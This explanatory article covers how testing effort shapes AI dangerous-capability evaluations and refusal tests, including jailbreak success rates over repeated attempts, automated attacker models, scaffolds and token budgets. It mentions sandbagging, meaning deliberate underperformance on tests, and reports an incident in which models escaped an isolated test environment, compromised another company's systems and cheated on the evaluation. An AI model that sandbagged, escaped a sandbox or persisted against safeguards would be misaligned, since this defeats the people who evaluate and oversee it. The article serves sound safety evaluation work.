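# Unequal elicitation effort in AI capability evaluations and refusal tests

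## What do capability evaluations and refusal tests measure?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, test each new model for safety before releasing it. Much of this testing consists of dangerous-capability evaluations and refusal tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it declines. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because users cannot access that ability. Both arguments depend on how hard the testers tried, since a test done with little effort can make a model look safer than it is.

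### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that developers look separately for dangerous capabilities and for a propensity to use them harmfully. It counted a model's resistance to malicious users who try to reach those capabilities as part of propensity, and refusal tests measure this resistance.

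Testers cannot observe either property directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Testers observe performance and infer competence. The inference also depends on the test set-up. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions".

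A model's benchmark score can reflect its refusals rather than its capabilities. In 2026, the outside testing company Vals AI ran ordinary benchmarks on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site DeepLearning.AI. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the questions in its place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The second set did not measure how much biology Claude Fable 5 had learned in training.

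Anthropic makes the same separation in its products by releasing some models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, explains that the two have identical weights (the numbers that training sets). They differ in their safeguards, which are any measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, including refusal training and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A question that gets an answer in one product can therefore go unanswered in the other. "Unwilling" is loose shorthand here, because the refusal may come from the model's own training or from a filter around it.

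### A dangerous-capability evaluation, step by step

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps: specify a measure of the harm, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the proxy to the harm. Developers usually also compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 broadly follows this pattern.

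A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers cannot let people attempt this, so they use proxy tasks that resemble parts of the process. Anthropic used two long planning tasks in virology, a set of virology questions with images, and a task about getting past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. Specialists also worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert).

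Elicitation is whatever testers do after training to bring out what a model can do or can be made to do. Refusals are an obstacle because a declined question scores the same as a wrong answer. To avoid this, developers use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the exercises with human participants and for several of the automated CB-1 scores. That snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

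Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for notable capability on the planning tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the image questions, the model scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.221, the human experts' average. It missed the threshold on the DNA task, where it met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Extrapolating from these results takes more judgement than scoring and comparison. Anthropic doubts that the DNA task is a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop it. It concluded from the evaluations as a whole that the model may cross CB-1, and it applied the corresponding protections.

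Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion for CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. It cited weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and few original ideas, and held the view "with some uncertainty". Testers make a rule-out claim when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it did poorly in testing.

Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on what the model could do for other users, which its average performance does not provide. Redwood Research therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how far models will get in a particular deployment. The testers stand in for a reference attacker, the person or group whose skill and resources they are supposed to match or exceed. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors, assigned to attack a system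 to find its weaknesses, stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers them and is more skilled per person, but it could not stand in for everyone who tinkers with openly published models. Under-elicitation is testing with less effort or skill than the people or conditions the test is meant to represent, which makes the score too low.

### A refusal test, step by step

In a refusal test, a model receives a set of harmful requests, a judge assesses its answers, and the results are reported as a rate. The judge may be a person or another language model that applies written criteria. In the basic version of Anthropic's test, the company sends single prompts across 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of answers that did not help with the requested harm. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places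 ahead of a conversation) and 99.53% with the one that Anthropic uses on its consumer website. The score therefore depends on the configuration tested as well as the model.

The result of a refusal test also depends on what the judge counts as refusing. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. The company's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers, including ones that discouraged drug use. A judge that checked only for an explicit refusal would presumably have passed them.

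Refusal tests differ most in how much effort goes into getting around refusals. In a direct-request test, testers state their requests plainly and make no such effort. In an adversarial safeguard test, people or programs search for a jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets harmful help despite the safeguards. In one of Anthropic's adversarial tests, the attacker is a helpful-only model. It can call the target up to 400 times, is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try another approach. An automatic check then determines whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files inside a sealed test environment.

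Many tests fall between these extremes. Anthropic also runs long conversations in which a language model plays a user who steers towards something harmful, following a persona and tactics that policy experts wrote beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. A fixed set of jailbreaks is a harder test than a plain request, but it does not adapt to the model as an attacker searching for a working jailbreak does.

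A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests, so developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Anthropic's harmless set covers the same 16 areas and seven languages as its harmful set, with requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. OpenAI also reports both measures together, and says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals.

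### Forms of elicitation, from cheap to expensive

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists most of the common elicitation techniques and gives a checklist for using them. Improving the prompt takes the least effort. Testers reword the task, or tell the model to plan and to split the problem into parts. Giving the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, takes more.

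Testers can also give a model several attempts at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten would then solve the task within ten attempts about 65% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, and a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail a hundred times in a row. Pass@k also counts successes that the user might not recognise. This hardly matters if the task is to break into a computer, because the attacker can see the result, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols might not know which one works.

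The same arithmetic applies to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. A jailbreak that works on 1% of independent tries has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. An attack success rate is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is stated.

A scaffold takes more work, because someone has to build and debug it. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work.

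With a scaffold in place, testers can let the model work for longer. This uses more inference compute, the computing spent while a model works on a task. Testers often measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main benchmarks. Few models can hold that much text at once, so whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could also submit revised answers. In one condition they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only confirmation that it had been saved.

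Testers can use a given number of tokens serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues plot the score against the tokens used, which gives a cumulative success curve. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the testers have measured only part of what the model can achieve under that set-up.

Testers usually leave fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on additional data, until last. They might train the model on worked examples of tasks like those in the test. This requires suitable examples, some expertise and a way to change the model's weights, which outsiders often lack. Redwood Research contrasts fine-tuning for one particular capability with prompting a helpful-only model, which is more convenient because testers can use the same model for many evaluations.

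This ordering by resources used is rough, since a very long run can use more than a small fine-tuning job. Evaluators can measure the elicitation budget, meaning the resources spent on elicitation, in tokens, attempts, money, computing time or expert hours, but there is no fixed way to convert between these units.

### From test results to release decisions

Most leading developers have written down what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such documents, which Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. The frameworks typically take an if-then form. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how crossing a lower threshold might lead a company to restrict a model to verified users, while crossing a higher one might rule out public release. Capability results determine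 how much depends on the safeguards, and refusal results help show whether the safeguards are adequate. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

In practice, developers apply thresholds less consistently than the documents suggest. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its own framework, then added safeguards and opened a trusted-access programme. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents this as a threshold working as intended. In the same month Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that this triggered no formal protocol, because Anthropic had no threshold for cyber capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling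 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, however, cites Mythos as a model that was kept off the public market because it crossed a high threshold. If *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is right about the missing threshold, Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement and not under a written cyber rule.

Google DeepMind's framework permits external deployment only after the company finds the capability assessment acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined one such assessment, a safety case for Gemini 2.5, and could not establish whether it had played any part in the release decision or was a piece of research.

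Governments mostly inform these decisions rather than make them. The AI Security Institute tests models itself and uses the results to advise the UK government on AI risks. Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

Outside testers can still change what a company ships. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both the capability assessment and the safeguards, and the biosecurity group SecureBio examined both before the launch. SecureBio received several variants of the flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, all from the same checkpoint, including one with no biological safeguards and others with the full production set. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the external filters switched off that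 rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening, while the variants with production safeguards refused them throughout. SecureBio reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task even without the filters. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 17 November.

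## How can too little testing effort make a model look safe?

Outside testers found weak refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had switched off the model's external filters for them. If they had tested only the production version, they would have seen nothing wrong. Tests done with too little effort tend to make a model look safer than it is.

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

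A single success shows that a model can break into a test computer, or that a jailbreak can get a harmful answer out of it, whereas a failure shows only that the testers' prompts, tools and attempts did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe successes as lower bounds on a model's capabilities. They argue that evaluations cannot supply upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark and 71% after another team gave it a new scaffold.

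Repeating a test reduces uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will still fail 100 attempts in a row about one time in twenty, and someone who later made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A developer who rules out a capability is claiming that no method within an attacker's reach would bring it out, and one who relies on refusals is claiming that no prompt within reach would get around them. More testing effort can disprove either claim, but it cannot undo a success that testers have already seen. Pass@k and the attack success rate over k attempts can therefore only rise or stay level as k grows. Reducing the effort lowers both numbers, which makes the model look safer.

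With too little effort, testers can underestimate both how often a model is able to give dangerous help and how often it can be made to give it. A person who wants such help needs a model that meets both conditions, so the risk depends roughly on the product of the two rates, and the errors compound. If each measured rate is a tenth of the true one, their product is a hundredth of the true product.

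All this assumes that recorded successes are real. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones, 100 attempts per request will produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, had the small model Llama 2 answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, recorded a success on all 50 requests. A language model, which also judged how specific and convincing the answers were, recorded a success on only 25. Testers who try harder therefore also need better scoring, or they will overestimate a model's danger instead of underestimating it.

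### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a dangerous task in 5% of attempts and complies with 1% of harmful requests. If testers make one attempt at each, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.05% chance that both succeed, or one in 2,000.

An attacker might try more often. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. For ten attempts at the task, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For a hundred attempts at getting round the refusal, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Multiplying these now gives about a 25% chance that the attacker succeeds at both.

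| Attempts at the task | Attempts at the refusal | Solves the task | Gives way | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 63% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 63% | 25% |

A developer that tested the capability thoroughly but sent each harmful request only once would get 0.4%. A developer that sent each request many times but didn't test the capability thoroughly would get 3.2%. Both figures look reassuring next to 25%, and neither developer could have found its mistake by putting more effort into the test it was already running well.

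The calculation depends on several assumptions, most importantly that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a hopeless approach will do worse.

The example also assumes that a jailbroken model keeps its ability. If the jailbreak halved the model's success rate on the task, from 5% to 2.5% per attempt, the final figure would fall from 25% to about 14%. The example further assumes that how often the model complies is unrelated to how often it succeeds. If it complies mainly with requests it is bad at fulfilling, multiplying the two rates overstates the danger.

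The 25% figure also assumes that a jailbreak, once found, works for all ten attempts at the task. If an attacker had to get around the refusal afresh each time, each try would have a 0.05% chance of full success, and 100 tries would raise that to only about 5%. The chance would be lower still if the provider noticed a long run of refused requests and closed the account.

### When some requests never break

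In the example, every harmful request has the same 1% chance of success. If instead 1% of requests always succeeded and the rest always failed, the attack success rate would be 1% whether each request was tried once or 100 times. Extra effort on the refusal side would then change nothing, and the bottom row of the table would fall from 25% to 0.4%.

A test with one attempt per request cannot tell these two models apart. Both would score about 1%, although a persistent attacker would succeed on 63% of requests with one model and 1% with the other. Testers have to repeat each request and record how the successes are spread across requests.

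Real models probably fall in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of breaking. They describe the spread of those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, the attack success rate after N attempts is then approximately

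1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When many requests have almost no chance of breaking, α is small and the attack success rate climbs slowly.

For instance, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 again give an average chance of 1% per attempt. About two-thirds of the requests would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, while a few would succeed often. After 100 attempts per request, the attack success rate would be a little over 20%. The same average can give a rate of 1%, about 20% or 63% after 100 attempts, depending on how much the chance of success varies between requests.

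The same mathematics applies to capability tests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems of varying difficulty falls much more slowly. A model that scores 5% on a set of tasks might solve each task 5% of the time, or it might reliably solve one task in twenty and never solve the others. Allowing ten attempts per task would greatly raise the score in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second.

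Even the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict attack success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error below two percentage points. Testers therefore don't always need to make as many attempts as an attacker would, if the attacker keeps using the same method.

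### Refusals scored as inability

Refusals also lower capability scores when testers count them as failures, as in one of Vals AI's two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models three times on each of the 39 hacking challenges in Cybench. Their software stopped a run when it detected a refusal, and the run counted as a failure unless the model had already solved the challenge. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs before using any tools and scored 0%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the zero to a policy filter and do not treat it as evidence that the model lacked the ability. The same model earned 88.4% of the available points on a set of defensive security investigations.

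Counting refusals as failures can greatly distort a comparison, as OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models show. Sol, the largest, refused 106 of its 117 runs and scored 9.4%, while the smaller Terra and Luna scored 65.8% and 79.5%. But Sol solved all 11 of the runs it did not refuse. With refusals excluded, Terra solved about 99% and Luna about 87%, which reverses the order. Eleven runs is a small sample, and Sol may have attempted only the easier or more innocent-looking challenges. Still, its 9.4% score does not show that it was the least capable of the three at hacking.

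Kassianik and colleagues printed the refusal counts beside the scores, so a careful reader can see that refusals affected the results. Someone who takes the score alone as evidence of inability, and then cites a refusal test as separate evidence of safety, counts the refusals twice. In the worked example, the model solves the task in 5% of attempts when it tries. If it tries only 1% of the time, a capability test that counts refusals as failures will give a score of 0.05%. Multiplying that by the 1% from the refusal test gives 0.0005%, which is a hundred times too low even for a single attempt. A single jailbreak would also undermine both safety arguments, because both depend on the model refusing.

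Benchmark designers treat refusals in different ways. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the stages of a computer break-in, reruns refused prompts and does not count them as capability failures. It recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages that involve writing exploits. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks relevant to weapons, lists refusal rates for each task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found no common protocol in tests of persuasion. It explains that scoring refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding them describes the model when it complies.

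In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues asked models what viruses, bacteria and toxins do, then scored the same runs twice, first excluding refusals and then counting them as failures. Claude Opus 5 came first with 50.3% when refusals were excluded. When they counted as failures, it fell to 42.3%, and Grok 4.6, which almost never refused, led with 44.1%.

Excluding refusals from the score also causes problems, because the questions a model answers are not a random sample. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on questions about transmissibility with one scaffold and 58% with another, because with the first it refused questions that it attempted and got wrong with the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that no simple correction can fix the way refusals distort capability scores. SecureBio had a similar problem with a molecular biology test, where Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the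 questions but did better on the rest than any other model. Its score on the full test could be much higher or lower than its score on the questions it answered.

A helpful-only model removes most of this uncertainty. But some refusals are harder to spot, because a model may attempt a task and leave out the part that matters. A check for explicit refusals would count that as an ordinary failure. Anthropic checked for this in its dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's documentation, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

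### How much effort is too little?

Testers have put in too little effort if the attacker they are meant to represent would get further with the model than they did. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of what a model would let a particular actor accomplish or, in some cases, what it could accomplish itself.

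Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Testers compare their own labour and skill with those of likely attackers. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do when something in deployment brings out behaviour it did not show in testing. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Even a large and skilled red team could miss this. Testers would have to train the model on the dangerous task, or find evidence that it is not holding back, such as scores that follow the trend of earlier models.

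The comparison with human attackers is not always enough. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. The models then compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. No human attacker was directing them, so an estimate of what lone criminals could achieve with the models would not have covered this behavior.

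Equal effort on capability and refusals is not a goal in itself under either approach. In the worked example, one attempt on each side gives an estimate of 0.05%, ten on each give about 4%, and a hundred on each give 63%. At least two of these estimates must be wrong for any given attacker, even though each test used the same number of attempts on both sides. The same number of attempts also doesn't mean the same effort, since one attempt to get past a refusal may take a few seconds, while one attempt at a hacking task may take hours of computing.

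Real attackers also divide their effort unevenly. Someone might copy a working jailbreak from a website in a minute and then spend weeks on the task. Someone running an openly published model can train its refusals away, which makes a refusal test of the original almost irrelevant. Where testing effort is useful also depends on the developer's safety argument. Once Anthropic had accepted that Claude Mythos 5.1 might cross the CB-1 threshold, its safety case for that threshold rested on the safeguards, and more effort to show that the model could cross it would have added little.

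### Can testers match everyone who comes later?

After a model is released, millions of users have years to find what a small team missed in a few weeks of testing. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and expected users to find techniques that improved its performance and bypassed its safeguards more thoroughly than they had. They had also spent far less on running the model than it would cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so an attacker with an ordinary budget could go further.

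Testers can miss a jailbreak that users later find, because users make far more attempts. If a jailbreak works once in 100,000 independent tries, testers who make 1,000 tries have about a 1% chance of finding it, while users who make a million tries between them will almost certainly find it.

Users outnumber testers, but testers can make up for this if developers give them advantages that users lack. With a helpful-only model, they can measure a capability without finding any jailbreak, so the number of jailbreaks users discover later does not affect that measurement. They can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. When they test safeguards, they can switch off one layer at a time or learn which layer blocked a request, as Anthropic's automated attacker does.

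Barnett and Thiergart, who were otherwise sceptical of evaluations, accepted this reply in principle for misuse by people, because testers need to find only what attackers could find, not everything the model can do. But they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important capabilities or ways of misusing them, and they doubted that testers could match a well-funded state. They also noted that developers might overlook the possibility of an attacker stealing the model's weights. The attacker could then fine-tune the model too, and the testers would lose much of their lead. The comparison with attackers does not help for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has found.

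Even a result obtained with special access can become outdated. A helpful-only model tested with this year's scaffold may do much better with next year's, so Redwood Research recommends that developers forecast improvements and repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and training methods advance. A rule-out claim then holds for a specified attacker using known methods, until the next round of tests. Retesting works for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access if a later test goes badly. If the model's weights are already public, a later test can still reveal the danger, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

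## How much do scaffolds and compute raise capability scores?

A developer who repeats an evaluation with a better scaffold and more compute may get a higher score from the same model. Researchers have measured this effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold, the number of tokens the model can use, or the number of answers it can submit. The gains range from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points, depending on the task and the model.

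### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put the gains from better prompts, tools and similar methods on a single scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a method raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would, its gain is 5. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and letting a second model pick the best had a gain above 26, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

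Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from the papers that introduced the methods rather than running their own experiments. Those papers probably favoured tasks on which the methods worked well. Davidson and colleagues also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as five times more training would. Much of what counted as elicitation in 2023 is now part of the model, because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into training.

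### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

Much of the current evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and colleagues compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the five main benchmarks, which cover command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), mathematics (FrontierMath), medical advice (HealthBench) and expert questions from many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam). The other two are hacking tests, for which they reused AISI's earlier results. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

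The experiment combined token budgets 10 to 1,000 times what benchmarks usually allow with automatic summaries of long attempts and the option to submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The software ended an attempt if the model kept submitting the same answer. All the main tests used ReAct, a plain scaffold that does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. McFadyen and colleagues did not tailor it to any benchmark, so a more determined tester could probably get higher scores from the same models.

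For each attempt, they recorded the best score it reached, s, and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, κ. The cumulative success curve at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i × 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where the sum runs over all N attempts, and 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if attempt i had reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. On most of the benchmarks, s is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure. An attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

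The table shows how much the average score rose between the most generous limit in common use and the limit in this experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Average gain ± spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
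| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

For the two large gains, the spread is almost as large as the average gain, so the averages are a poor guide to any single model. The FrontierMath sample also has only 12 problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points and the average gain amounts to between one and two extra problems.

HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the tested limit was more than 600 times the usual one. SWE-Bench Pro scores also hardly changed, but that benchmark's usual limit was already higher than the limit tested on any of the other four benchmarks.

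AISI's summary of its work on this subject, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains would have looked much bigger from a lower starting point, and some published tests stop SWE-Bench Pro attempts after the equivalent of about 470,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 sources they checked, so readers often cannot tell where in this range a published score falls. They recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against token limits instead of a single score.

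### Hacking tasks and newer models

All ten models that took the 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, equivalent to 0.3 points over the final doubling from 25 million to 50 million tokens. With five attempts at each task, two late successes out of 355 attempts would meet it.

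Other results suggest that the late gains are substantial. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points. An attempt with the full limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would miss successes that a lone criminal could easily afford.

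A low token limit matters most for long tasks. AISI found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget changes a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI elsewhere says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

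Newer models often make better use of a large budget, but not on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with budget once the model had begun to succeed. The rank correlation between steepness and release date, which would be 1 if every newer model climbed more steeply than every older one, was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It was 0.20 or lower on SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens.

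Where newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, a small fixed token budget understates the newer models most and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's estimate of the past year's growth in time horizons on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

A curve can also flatten either because the model is stuck or because it has little of the task left to do. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time at even the longest ones with only 2.5 million tokens, so testers would need harder tasks to find out what those two models can do with more tokens.

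### Who tells the model that it is right?

McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks with and without feedback on each answer. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the feedback was the number of points earned.

Allowing more than one answer helped in both conditions. On average, the share of attempts with a correct answer rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-Bench Pro gained far more from extra answers than from extra tokens beyond the usual limit, so a tester who allowed a huge token budget but accepted only one answer would have missed most of that improvement.

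Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a model eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this may be because models could already check their work by running code. Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and many of its questions have short answers, so some of the improvement may come from ruling out wrong guesses. The team had removed multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't simply eliminate the listed options one by one.

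Whether an attacker would have such feedback depends on the attack. AISI ran its hacking tests only with feedback, which is reasonable because intruders can usually see whether they have got in. On a real system, though, a failed exploit can crash the target or alert its defenders, and the attacker may not get another try.

A score that depends on immediate feedback would be too high for a novice in a laboratory, who doesn't get feedback that quickly. The same score would be less misleading for an experienced biologist because they could reject many bad answers without doing an experiment.

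Even without feedback, an attempt earned credit if any of its answers was correct, so achieving these success rates in practice would require some ability to recognise a good answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

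### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers also have to decide how to divide a token budget among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their data to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the other three benchmarks.

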